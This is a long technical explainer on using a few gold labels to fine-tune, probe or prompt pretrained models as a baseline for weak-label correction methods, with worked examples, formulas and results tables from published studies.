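# Training or prompting strong pretrained models on a few gold labels, as a baseline for weak-label correction

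## What the gold-only baseline is and what it is compared with

Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, and correct labels, called gold labels, are expensive because a competent person has to produce each one. A common way to save money is to collect many cheap labels, some of them wrong, and use a statistical method to limit the damage from the errors. A simpler method is to adapt a large pretrained model using only the few gold labels available. This is the gold-only baseline, which the more elaborate method ought to beat.

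Suppose a company wants a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It writes a few keyword rules, which label 20,000 reviews in seconds but make many mistakes. These are called weak labels because they are cheap to produce but known to be wrong some of the time. The company also pays an expert to read another 100 reviews carefully and label them. The expert's labels are called gold labels because the company trusts them to be correct.

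*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a real dataset much like this one, with 20,000 training reviews from the film site IMDb and five rules. One rule marks a review as positive if it contains "beautiful", "handsome" or "talented", and another marks it as negative if it contains "than this", "than the film" or "than the movie". Each rule is a labelling function, a small program that either assigns a label or abstains. Together, the five rules label 87.58% of the reviews (their coverage), and their majority vote is correct 73.86% of the time.

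Weak labels also come from crowd workers and from other models. A weak teacher is a smaller or less capable model whose predictions serve as labels for a stronger one. Even a strong model can be an unreliable labeller. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a leading commercial language model was right 74.9% of the time on one benchmark when asked whether answers were coherent with a given text, which is hardly better than the film-review keywords.

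A pretrained model has learned from a very large body of general text or images, and it can be adapted to a task in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training on examples of the task and changes some or all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A linear probe leaves the weights frozen and fits a linear classifier to the model's internal representations. In-context examples are labelled examples placed in the prompt, with no training. Any of these methods is a gold-only baseline if gold labels are the only task labels used. A hundred gold labels may be enough if pretraining has already supplied most of the relevant knowledge, because the labels then only have to elicit it.

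### How correction methods work

Weak-label correction covers any method that compensates for errors in weak labels before or during training. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys 62 such methods and explains why they are needed. Neural networks can fit a training set completely however many of its labels are wrong, and a network that has memorised the errors does badly on new data. But networks tend to learn simple, general patterns before they memorise the exceptions, and several correction methods exploit that delay.

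Filtering, or sample selection, drops examples whose labels look wrong. The usual sign is a high loss early in training, where loss measures how much the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Reweighting keeps every example but multiplies its loss by a weight, which is small for suspect labels and large for credible ones.

Relabelling replaces the weak label ỹ with αỹ + (1 − α)ŷ, a mixture of the weak label and the model's own prediction ŷ, where α expresses confidence in the weak label. This softens correct labels as well as wrong ones, and *Efficient Adaptive Label Refinement for Label Noise Learning* (2025) notes that the model may then underfit the correct ones.

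Noise-corrected losses use an estimate of how often examples of each true class receive each weak label. Suppose the rules label 30% of negative reviews as positive and 10% of positive reviews as negative. If the model assigns a review a 90% probability of being positive, the probability that its weak label is positive is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The loss compares this adjusted probability with the weak label.

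In self-training, a model labels examples for its own further training. *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard recipe: train on the labelled data, predict labels for the rest, keep the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and train again. If the model is confident in a wrong label, training on that label can reinforce the mistake.

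Many of these methods assume that errors depend only on the true class, as with the 30% and 10% above. Keyword rules violate that assumption because their errors also depend on the text. A rule that labels any review containing "talented" as positive will mislabel every scathing review that praises a "talented" cast, and a model can learn to associate the word with the label as easily as it learns real signs of sentiment. Song and colleagues call this instance-dependent noise and observe that most algorithms at the time did not address it.

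### The four arms of a fair comparison

With 20,000 weak labels and 100 gold ones, the company has four broad options. A fair experiment uses the same pretrained model for all four.

| Arm | The 20,000 rule-labelled reviews | The 100 expert-labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-only | Left out | Fine-tuning, a linear probe or in-context examples |
| Weak-only | Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels as they stand | Left out |
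| Corrected weak labels | Filtering, reweighting, relabelling, a corrected loss or self-training | Whatever use the method makes of correct labels |
| Weak-then-gold | Ordinary fine-tuning first | Ordinary fine-tuning second |

Papers also call the last arm continuous fine-tuning or sequential SFT (supervised fine-tuning). It uses both kinds of label but no correction method. If the experiment omits it, readers can't tell whether a corrected model beats the gold-only baseline because of the correction or only because of the extra 20,000 reviews. For the same reason, the corrected model should also get a second round of fine-tuning on the gold labels if that helps.

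A paper that compares only the corrected and weak-only arms can show that correcting the labels is better than using them raw, but not whether the rules were worth writing at all, which the company also needs to know.

### Gold labels that a method has already spent

Correction methods often train the final model without gold labels, but they may still need some for a validation set, the labelled examples held out of training and used to choose settings or decide when to stop. Stopping at the right time is especially important with weak labels, because the model is at its best after it has learned the general patterns and before it has memorised the errors. Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop, because a model that reproduces the mistakes of the keyword rules scores well on a validation set labelled by the same rules.

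If the company uses its 100 expert labels for validation, it pays the expert the same fee as if it had trained on them, and the labels still influence which model it keeps. This is probably an inefficient use of them, because validation reduces the 100 labels to one accuracy figure per candidate model, whereas training can adjust the model on each of the 100 reviews. Validation sets are often far larger than this. The IMDb dataset above comes with 2,500 correct validation labels. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned directly on the validation sets of eight such datasets, the resulting models beat the correction methods in almost all cases.

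Weak-label methods can also use gold labels in other ways. Song and colleagues note that corrected losses generally need clean data, or comparable prior knowledge, to estimate the error rates accurately, and that some reweighting methods learn their weights by minimising the loss on a small clean set. In *AutoWS-Bench-101*, Roberts, Li and colleagues (2022) tested methods that use 100 correct labels to generate labelling rules (labelling functions) automatically. They compared these methods with plain logistic regression, which is the right kind of control because it was trained on the same 100 labels.

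### The history of the complaint

Oliver, Odena and colleagues (2018) had already raised this objection about semi-supervised learning, which combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one. For *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms*, they reimplemented several leading methods on one network architecture and gave each method, and the labelled-only baseline, the same 1,000 trials to find good settings. The baseline improved a great deal. An earlier paper had reported that one method cut the error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from the baseline's 34.85% to 12.36% with 4,000 labels. In the reimplementation, the baseline's error rate was 20.26% and the same method cut it to 16.37%. The two papers used different networks, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of the reported gain seems to have come from a poorly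 tuned baseline.

Oliver and colleagues then tried a baseline that the field rarely reported. They pretrained the same network on ImageNet, a much larger labelled image collection, and fine-tuned it on the 4,000 labels. Its error was 12.09%, against 13.13% for the best semi-supervised method, and they had not tuned the baseline. Part of that advantage came from similar classes in the two collections. When they removed these classes from ImageNet, the error rose to 12.91%, about level with the semi-supervised result. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results. The baseline's strength therefore depended on how relevant the pretraining was to the task.

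They also criticised the validation sets. Papers on SVHN commonly trained on 1,000 labels and kept about 7,000 more for choosing settings, although anyone who really had those 7,000 labels would train on them. To see what a realistic validation set could do, Oliver and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a measured error rate is likely to stray from the true one:

P(|measured − true| < p) > 1 − 2 exp(−2np²)

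Here n is the number of validation examples and p is the largest acceptable deviation. For 95% confidence of being within one percentage point, n has to be nearly 20,000. With the company's 100 reviews, the guaranteed margin is about 14 points. This is a worst-case bound. For a classifier that is right 85% of the time, an ordinary estimate gives about 7 points, which is still wider than most differences between competing methods. The difference between two methods can be easier to measure than either score if both are tested on the same examples, because they tend to make the same errors. But when Oliver and colleagues compared methods this way on SVHN, using validation sets of 100 images, a tenth the size of the training set, the noise still exceeded the differences between methods.

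They did not train on the validation labels, but *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) did. The task is to find where an object is in a picture when the training labels give only what the picture contains. These labels are weak in a slightly different sense, since "duck" may be correct but doesn't give the duck's location. The paper argues that such labels alone are not enough to locate the object, because if water is a better sign of a duck picture than the duck's feet are, even a perfect model of the labels will highlight the water. Earlier work had got around this by tuning its settings on images with hand-drawn boxes or masks, and sometimes on the test images themselves.

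Choe and colleagues tuned six methods on the same small set of fully annotated images, with 30 random trials of settings each, on three datasets and three network architectures. One was class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method that turns a classifier's internal activations into a heat map. The other five were meant to improve on CAM, but none did so by more than 0.2 points on average. The six were compared with a baseline, a simple network trained directly on the annotated images. On ImageNet, with 10 of these images per class, the baseline located 66.3% of objects correctly, against 63.8% for the best existing methods. On a collection of bird photographs, with about 5 per class, it located 92.0%, against 70.8%. On OpenImages, it scored 68.7 on a measure of pixel-level precision, against 59.5.

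The bird result is large partly because every picture shows a bird, so five images for each of 200 species give the baseline 1,000 examples of one kind of object. On ImageNet, which is a harder test, the baseline needed 8 to 10 annotated images per class to overtake CAM, compared with 1 or 2 on the other datasets. CAM remained useful when there were no annotated images, since the baseline then has nothing to train on.

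If a method can choose its settings without gold labels, it can still use those labels for training. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, confirmed that localization gets markedly worse when there are no hand-drawn boxes to tune on. When they tuned on automatically generated approximate boxes instead, performance was comparable to tuning on the real ones.

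Zhang and colleagues updated the 2018 comparison with two modern pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They chose all settings using only unlabelled data, and picked six tasks on which the frozen models did poorly, with between 1 and 80 labels per class. On average, the gold-only baseline, fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, matched or beat four semi-supervised methods. It still left room for improvement. When they pooled the predictions of several of these fine-tuned models into one set of labels and trained on the result, they outperformed the existing semi-supervised methods on most tasks.

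### What counts as winning

The baseline wins on a task if it is at least as accurate as the best corrected model when both start from the same pretrained model and use the same total number of gold labels. That total must include labels used for validation, estimating error rates, writing rules and choosing a prompt, but not the test set, which must be kept for the final measurement. A tie goes to the baseline because it reaches the same accuracy without the rules, the 20,000 extra reviews or the correction method. This is a little harsh on correction when the weak labels already exist at no extra cost, but even then the method adds complexity without improving accuracy.

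The comparison needs several random draws of 100 reviews, because one draw may by chance give much better results than another. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one model's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 740 test examples.

The result of the comparison also depends on the number of gold labels. The rules will probably be worth having with two expert-labelled reviews, but probably not with 10,000. The crossover point, somewhere in between, is the number of gold labels at which the gold-only baseline catches up with the best method that also uses weak labels. Zhu and colleagues recommend that every paper proposing a correction method report how many gold labels the gold-only baseline needs to match that method. *From Theory to Decision Rule* (2026), a paper on medical images, looks for a related threshold, the number of gold labels at which adding weak labels starts to make the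 model worse.

A corrected model that beats the baseline still has to be compared with weak-then-gold training. If the two score the same, the weak labels were worth collecting but the correction was unnecessary.

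## Fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of gold labels

To build the gold-only baseline, the company fine-tunes a pretrained model on its 100 expert-labelled reviews. It first has to decide how the model will output its answer, which weights to update and how long to train. With so few labels, these decisions can change accuracy by ten points or more, so a correction method may beat the baseline only because the baseline was set up badly.

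### A new output layer or the existing vocabulary

The last layer of a language model gives a score to every word in its vocabulary. To make a classifier, people usually replace this layer with a new one, called a head, which computes softmax(Wh). Here h is the model's vector for the text, W has one row of numbers per class, and softmax turns the scores Wh into probabilities. W starts out random, so it contains nothing from pretraining. For RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model with 355 million weights, a two-class task adds 2,048 new parameters, which is a lot to learn from 32 examples (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020, *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*).

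Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the vocabulary layer. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, called their version pattern-exploiting training (PET). A pattern turns the input into a fill-in-the-blank question, for example by adding "It was ___." to a film review, and a verbalizer assigns a word to each class, such as "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. If s(w) is the model's score for word w in the blank, the probability of a positive review is

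exp(s(great)) / [exp(s(great)) + exp(s(terrible))]

Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the correct word. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so it can do part of the task before it is fine-tuned on any labels.

Gao and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a new classification head to fine-tuning with a fill-in-the-blank prompt on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. With 16 training labels per class, RoBERTa-large scored 81.4% with the new head and 92.7% with the prompt. It scored 83.6% with the prompt and no fine-tuning.

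They also varied the two words. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative gave 91.5%. Using "terrible" for positive and "great" for negative gave 83.2%, still above the new head. On this task, much of the gain seems to come from reusing trained parts of the model, whatever the words mean. The words mattered more on SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Yes", "maybe" and "no" gave 77.2% when matched to their natural labels and 60.6% when shuffled, compared with 48.4% for a new head.

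A new head can do better than the vocabulary layer. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the new head scored 33.9 on a correlation measure, while filling in the blank in a hand-written pattern scored 9.3. Gao and colleagues suggest that the second score is low because ungrammatical sentences are too unlike the text the model was trained on. They think the fill-in-the-blank method suits tasks that have short inputs and few classes and can be phrased naturally as a blank.

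### Changing all the weights or adding a few

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. For a frozen matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the size of the correction. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model.

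In RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of the model, each relevant matrix is 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 weights. With r = 8, A and B together hold 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 weights. Adapting two matrices in each of the 12 layers therefore means training 294,912 parameters, which agrees with the 0.3 million that Hu and colleagues report. Full fine-tuning trains 125 million. LoRA averaged 87.2 on the GLUE collection of language tasks, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning in earlier work.

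GLUE tasks have thousands of training examples or more, so this result does not show that LoRA helps with 100 labels. LoRA can still overfit, since 294,912 parameters is almost 3,000 per label when there are 100 labels. Its main benefit is making much larger models practical to fine-tune. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

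### Training long after the model fits the examples

With batches of 16, one pass through 100 reviews takes 7 steps. The original recipe for BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, recommends three passes (epochs). That would be 21 steps, which is probably far too few.

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) cut three training sets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned BERT-large 25 times on each set. After three epochs, many runs had failed, meaning they did no better than always guessing the most common class. When the researchers trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, only one run failed across the three tasks. The failures had therefore come from too few steps rather than too few examples, although accuracy was still lower than with the full data.

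They recommend 20 epochs, a small learning rate and training until the loss on the training examples is almost zero. On RTE, another task about whether one sentence follows from another, overfitting did not lower accuracy on held-out examples, even when the training loss reached 0.00001.

Training on gold labels probably doesn't need the early stopping that weak labels require, because gold labels contain few errors to memorise. The model also starts from weights that represent language well, and small steps need not move it far from them. It may become overconfident, but that doesn't affect accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues didn't test sets of 100 or fewer examples, so using their experiment to support long training on sets that small is an extrapolation.

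*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct support with its T-Few recipe. T-Few trains on 20 to 70 examples for 1,000 steps with batches of 8, so it uses each example about 114 to 400 times. It keeps the model from the last step.

### Accuracy by label count, 2020 to 2022

Schick and Schütze used RoBERTa-large to compare PET with ordinary fine-tuning, which adds a new head, at several label counts. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, then that of PET.

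| Gold labels in total | Restaurant ratings, 5 classes | News topics, 4 classes | Question topics, 10 classes | Sentence inference, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 / 52.9 | 25.0 / 87.5 | 10.1 / 63.8 | 34.2 / 41.8 |
| 50 | 44.8 / 60.0 | 82.1 / 86.3 | 52.5 / 66.2 | 45.6 / 63.9 |
| 100 | 53.0 / 61.9 | 86.0 / 88.3 | 62.9 / 69.2 | 47.9 / 74.7 |
| 1,000 | 63.0 / 64.8 | 86.9 / 86.9 | 70.5 / 72.7 | 73.1 / 85.3 |

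Ordinary fine-tuning was at or near chance on all four tasks with 10 labels, but had almost caught up on the first three with 1,000. A paper that uses a new head and 10 labels as its gold-only baseline is therefore comparing its method with one that performs at or near chance.

PET fine-tunes a separate model for each of several patterns, uses these models together to label a large set of unlabelled texts, and trains a final classifier on their predictions. It is therefore related to self-training and not strictly a gold-only method. An iterative version, iPET, reached 87.5% on news topics with no gold labels, slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning achieved with 1,000. For that task, the model had evidently learned what it needed in pretraining, and the patterns were enough to elicit that knowledge.

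Gao and colleagues' method, LM-BFF, doesn't use the unlabelled texts. It fine-tunes with a blank, searches for good patterns automatically and adds one solved example per class to each input. It uses 16 labels per class for training and another 16 per class for choosing settings. Across 15 tasks, it beat a new head by 11 points on average. On SST-2 it reached 93.0%, close to the 95.0% that ordinary fine-tuning achieves on the full training set. On SNLI its best version reached 79.7%, well short of the 92.6% achieved with full data. It kept its advantage over a new head on SNLI until about 256 labels per class. Gao and colleagues used SST-2 and SNLI to develop the method, so these two scores may be slightly inflated.

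*Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) presents SetFit, which needs no pattern. SetFit starts from a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into a single vector. It trains the encoder on pairs of labelled texts, pulling their vectors together when the labels match and pushing them apart when the labels differ. It then fits logistic regression to the vectors. K labelled texts form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 labelled reviews give 4,950 pairs for training the encoder, but the logistic regression still has only 100 labels.

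The next table gives average scores on five datasets, some of which use measures other than accuracy. The number in brackets is the standard deviation over 10 draws of training examples.

| Method | 8 labels per class | 64 labels per class |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with a new head | 43.0 (5.2) | 69.7 (7.8) |
| ADAPET, an extension of PET | 58.3 (3.6) | 73.8 (2.2) |
| T-Few, 3 billion weights | 63.4 (1.9) | 70.3 (1.5) |
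| SetFit, 110 million weights | 62.3 (4.9) | 75.3 (1.3) |

With 64 labels per class, the best few-label method scored almost 10 points below the new head trained on all the data, which scored 84.8. The gap depended heavily on the task. On customer reviews, SetFit scored 88.5 with 8 labels per class, compared with 92.4 for the new head trained on all the data. On a dataset of emotions, SetFit scored 76.2 with 64 labels per class, compared with 92.6 for the new head trained on all the data.

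T-Few starts from T0, a model already fine-tuned on many labelled datasets from other tasks. It keeps T0's weights fixed and learns vectors that scale some of the model's internal activations up or down. It also adds two losses to the usual one. The first lowers the probability of wrong answers, and the second stops short answers from having an unfair advantage. In a test that fine-tuned all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter T0, adding these two losses raised median accuracy on nine datasets from 60.7% to 63.3%. Liu and colleagues sum the three losses without weighting them, because a user with few labels couldn't tune the weighting.

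RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks, tests how well such methods transfer. Each task comes with 50 labels and no validation set, and the organisers keep the test labels hidden. In September 2022, the 11-billion-parameter T-Few scored 75.8, ahead of the human baseline of 73.5. A larger SetFit model scored 71.3, PET scored 69.6, and GPT-3, prompted with examples, scored 62.7. RAFT's results are the most relevant from this period for a company with 50 or 100 labels, because nobody could tune on thousands of extra labels from the same tasks.

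### Newer and larger models

These methods are still used. *ALPET* (2025), for example, uses PET to find sentences that need a citation in Wikipedia editions with few labelled examples. But RoBERTa and T0 are old and small by current standards, so their scores probably understate what a strong model can do with the same labels.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, fine-tuned models on eight datasets, using from 10 labels to the full training set. The models included Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, each with 7 billion weights, which they trained with LoRA on examples phrased as instructions. Models tuned this way came close to their full-data scores with only 10 labels.

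BERT and RoBERTa with a new head often needed far more labels to match the best of the newer models. They needed 40 labels to sort spoken commands by intent, 200 to sort questions by type, 2,500 to sort news by topic, and 20,000 for SST-2, the task most like the company's. A correction method built on RoBERTa could therefore beat RoBERTa trained only on gold labels and still lose to a newer model with 10 gold labels.

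This efficiency may come partly from the models having seen the datasets before. Pecher and colleagues found that large models do much better on datasets that were in their training data, which probably includes well-known benchmarks like SST-2 but not the company's own reviews. They also attribute most of the variation between label counts to the examples in the prompt rather than the training examples, which suggests that the labels mainly elicited an ability the models already had.

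Proprietary data reduces the problem of familiarity. In *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2026) fine-tuned the open model Vicuna 13B on a market research firm's past studies of ten product categories to write down the need underlying a customer review. For example, one reviewer complained that a toothbrush no longer had a 30-second timer, and a professional analyst inferred a need to know how long to spend on each step of oral care. In blind evaluations by professionals, the fine-tuned model did at least as well as analysts and much better than the same kind of model without fine-tuning. This is good evidence that expert examples can teach a model a specialist's conventions, but the task was writing rather than classification, and the paper doesn't report how accuracy changes across 10, 50 and 100 labels.

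### Why runs differ

Fine-tuning the same model twice with the same settings can give quite different results. The differences can come from the sample of labelled reviews or from the random seed, which determines the initial values of a new head, the order of the examples and which units dropout temporarily switches off.

Mosbach and colleagues isolated the effect of the seed by fine-tuning BERT-large 25 times on the same data. On RTE, the original recipe gave a mean accuracy of 50.9%, below the 53% from always choosing the more common answer, although its best run reached 67.5%. Their recipe raised the mean to 67.3% and cut the standard deviation from 4.5 points to 2.7. On CoLA, it mainly eliminated the bad runs, cutting the standard deviation from 25.6 to 1.8 but improving the best run only from 64.6 to 65.3.

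In the failed runs, the lower layers received almost no training signal (vanishing gradients) and barely changed. The remedy includes a detail of Adam, the usual training algorithm, that the original BERT recipe left out. This detail, called bias correction, multiplies the step size at step t by

√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

with the usual settings. The factor is 0.32 at the first step, falls to about 0.15 and has risen only to 0.36 by step 140, which is where 20 epochs on the company's 100 reviews would end. On a small dataset, then, bias correction makes every step much smaller, which helps to prevent the early damage. A lower learning rate and longer training have a similar effect.

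Failed runs are easy to spot from their training loss, without setting aside any labels for validation. On a two-class task, the loss stays near −ln(½), or about 0.69, the loss from giving both classes equal probability. The company can discard such a run and start again. It can't use training loss to detect the remaining differences between runs, because runs with the same loss may still differ in accuracy on new reviews.

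The choice of sample is harder to deal with. In the SetFit experiments, the new head's score on the emotion dataset had a standard deviation of 17.2 points across draws, even with 64 labels per class, compared with 1.3 for SetFit. Researchers can draw many samples and report the average, but the company has only one. When Pecher and colleagues required the small fine-tuned models to win by more than the usual variation between runs, the number of labels needed rose by 100 to 200% on average.

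### Validation labels in few-shot papers

Many few-shot papers dealt with this variation by trying many settings and keeping the best, but they didn't count the labels used to choose it in their reported total. The same undercounting affects correction methods.

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes tuned few-shot learning, in which researchers choose settings using a large validation set, from true few-shot learning, in which they have only the few training labels. Perez, Kiela and Cho object, as Oliver and colleagues did earlier, that the validation labels could have been used for training.

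One study trained ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on SuperGLUE (a set of eight language tasks), on 32 labels. It tried 16 combinations of two settings: when to stop training and what share of words to blank out. The combination that did best on the validation set averaged 77.2, compared with 73.9 for the average combination.

They then tried to choose the settings using only the 32 training labels. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on most of the labels and tests on the rest, gave an average score of 73.0. Minimum description length, a related criterion that tests the model on each portion of the data after training on the earlier portions, gave 73.4. Both scores were slightly worse than choosing at random, and both were below PET's published score of 74.1, which ADAPET had supposedly beaten. The 77.2 is somewhat inflated, since the same validation examples served to choose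 the settings and to score them, but someone with only 32 labels could have found those settings only by luck.

Choosing a prompt was no easier. With five labelled examples and an average of 12 candidate prompts for each of 41 kinds of factual question, the two criteria picked prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best, closing only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. Using up to 40 examples did not clearly help. A preliminary analysis of ADAPET suggested that choosing better-than-average settings would take several thousand labels.

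Researchers disagree about how to choose training settings with so few labels. Schick and Schütze used no validation set and relied on settings from earlier work. Gao and colleagues compare that to "shooting in the dark", and used a validation set the same size as the training set. *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) notes that the published LM-BFF scores came from choosing among three batch sizes and three learning rates on that set. Under the accounting rule in the previous section, LM-BFF's result on SST-2 therefore counts as using 64 labels, not 32. Perez and colleagues doubt that fixed settings entirely avoid the use of extra labels, because somebody may have used validation labels to design the method.

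### Choosing settings with 50 labels

Suppose the company trains on 50 of its reviews and uses the other 50 to choose between two settings. The measured accuracy of a setting with true accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) on n random reviews. For 80% accuracy and 50 reviews, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. A true difference of 3 points is about half that, so the company can't reliably tell from these 50 reviews which setting is better.

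Testing both settings on the same reviews helps a little. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of reviews, and the better setting is 3 points more accurate. With 50 validation labels, the standard error of the difference is √((0.10 − 0.03²)/50), or about 4.5 points, and the company would pick the better setting about three times in four. The company would need about 440 validation labels for the 3-point difference to equal two standard errors.

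Trying more settings also inflates the winning score. If nine settings all had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors, the best score on 50 reviews would average about 88%. Real settings make similar errors, so the effect is smaller, but the company still can't use the winning score as an estimate of accuracy.

Schick and Schütze's experiment gives an idea of how much those 50 labels could have helped if used for training. Going from 50 to 100 training labels improved ordinary fine-tuning by 2.3 to 10.4 points and PET by 1.9 to 10.8 points, depending on the task.

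The company should therefore fix the following choices before it looks at any accuracy figure:

- the pretrained model, and either a new head or a particular pattern and set of label words;
- full fine-tuning or LoRA, including the rank r and the constant α;
- the loss, learning rate, warm-up and batch size;
- the number of steps, with a commitment to keep the final model;
- the number of runs and how to combine their predictions.

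The baseline can take its hyperparameters from a recipe that worked on other tasks, such as T-Few or the one from Mosbach and colleagues. Perez and colleagues warn against copying settings tuned on the same benchmark, because those settings carry information from its validation labels.

If there is no good reason to prefer one pattern, the company can use several and combine their predictions, as PET does. Gao and colleagues found that PET's four hand-written patterns together scored 71.9% on a sentence-inference task, against 68.3% for their own single pattern. When the baseline is compared with a correction method, the same restriction has to apply to both methods, because a correction method usually has its own extra settings, and 50 gold labels are no better for choosing those.

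## Linear probes and in-context examples, and how they compare with fine-tuning

To fine-tune a model, the company has to choose many settings, and 100 labels are too few to choose them well. Linear probes and in-context examples, the other two gold-only methods, don't change the model's weights and have fewer settings. The company chooses a layer, a token and a penalty for a linear probe, and only a prompt for in-context examples. Both methods depend more than fine-tuning does on what the model learned in pretraining.

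### How a linear probe works

The company runs each of its 100 reviews through the frozen model once and saves a vector h, the activations at one layer for one token. In most generative language models, a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so researchers usually take the last token, which comes after the whole review. The probe estimates the probability that a review is positive as

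p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w has one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

Here N is the number of labelled reviews, and y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The sum measures how badly the probe fits the labels, and the last term penalises large weights, with α setting how strongly. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this loss to test whether a model's activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

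The penalty matters because h is long. In Llama 2 7B it has 4,096 entries, so a probe can usually fit 100 reviews perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the probe will work on new reviews. The penalty favours small weights, which tend to separate the two classes by a wide margin.

The last layer isn't always the best one to probe. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. The two classes separated well in the early to middle layers, but in later layers the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 two-class tasks and got the best results from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, roughly halfway through the model. The company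 can't choose reliably among dozens of layers with 100 labels, so it should use a layer that worked on other tasks, or use several layers together.

### Why a few labels can be enough

Suppose the vectors of positive reviews scatter around one point and those of negative reviews around another. The scatter has a standard deviation of 1 in each of k directions, and the two points are a distance 2m apart. A simple classifier averages the labelled vectors of each class and assigns a new review to the nearer average. With N labels, split evenly, its expected accuracy is about

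Φ(m² / √(m² + k/N))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term k/N is the error in the estimated direction from one class to the other. It shrinks as labels accumulate, and the accuracy approaches a ceiling of Φ(m).

With k = 50 and nearly separable classes (m = 2), the classifier gets about 91% right with 10 labels and 97% with 100, and its ceiling is 97.7%. If the classes overlap heavily (m = 0.5), more labels help slowly and never help much. Accuracy is 54% with 10 labels, 61% with 100 and 68% with 1,000, and the ceiling is 69%. Irrelevant directions also reduce accuracy. With m = 2 and 100 labels, raising k from 50 to 4,096 lowers it from 97% to about 73%.

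Logistic regression is a different classifier and real activations are less tidy, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. But they do show that a probe is limited to the separation that pretraining produced, whereas fine-tuning can move the classes further apart.

### Probe accuracy from 10 to 400 labels

*Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* (Buckmann and Hill, 2024) compares a linear probe on the last layer of a compressed Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 answering without any examples (zero-shot) on 17 sentence-classification tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the tasks, averaged over 50 random data splits.

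| Task | 10 labels | 30 | 100 | 250 | 400 | GPT-4, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines, 2 classes | 86 | 93 | 97 | 98 | 99 | 72 |
| Movie reviews, 2 classes | 85 | 89 | 90 | 91 | 91 | 92 |
| Spam, 2 classes | 69 | 81 | 90 | 93 | 93 | 92 |
| Emotions in tweets, 4 classes | 62 | 71 | 76 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Central banking, 3 classes | 46 | 53 | 58 | 62 | 63 | 67 |
| Mean of all 17 tasks | 69 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 77 |

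The probe eventually beat GPT-4 on 13 of the 17 tasks. Buckmann and Hill set the penalty to the smallest value on their software's default list instead of tuning it on extra labels, so the label counts don't leave out a validation set for the penalty.

The clickbait results resemble the nearly separable case above. On central banking, accuracy was levelling off at 63%, which suggests that the classes overlap in this model's activations and that another few hundred labels wouldn't help much. On movie reviews, the task closest to the company's, accuracy reached 90% with 100 labels.

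A careful user needs some labels to check GPT-4's predictions, even though GPT-4 made them without any. Buckmann and Hill found that a user with enough labels to tell confidently which method was better usually had enough to train a strong probe.

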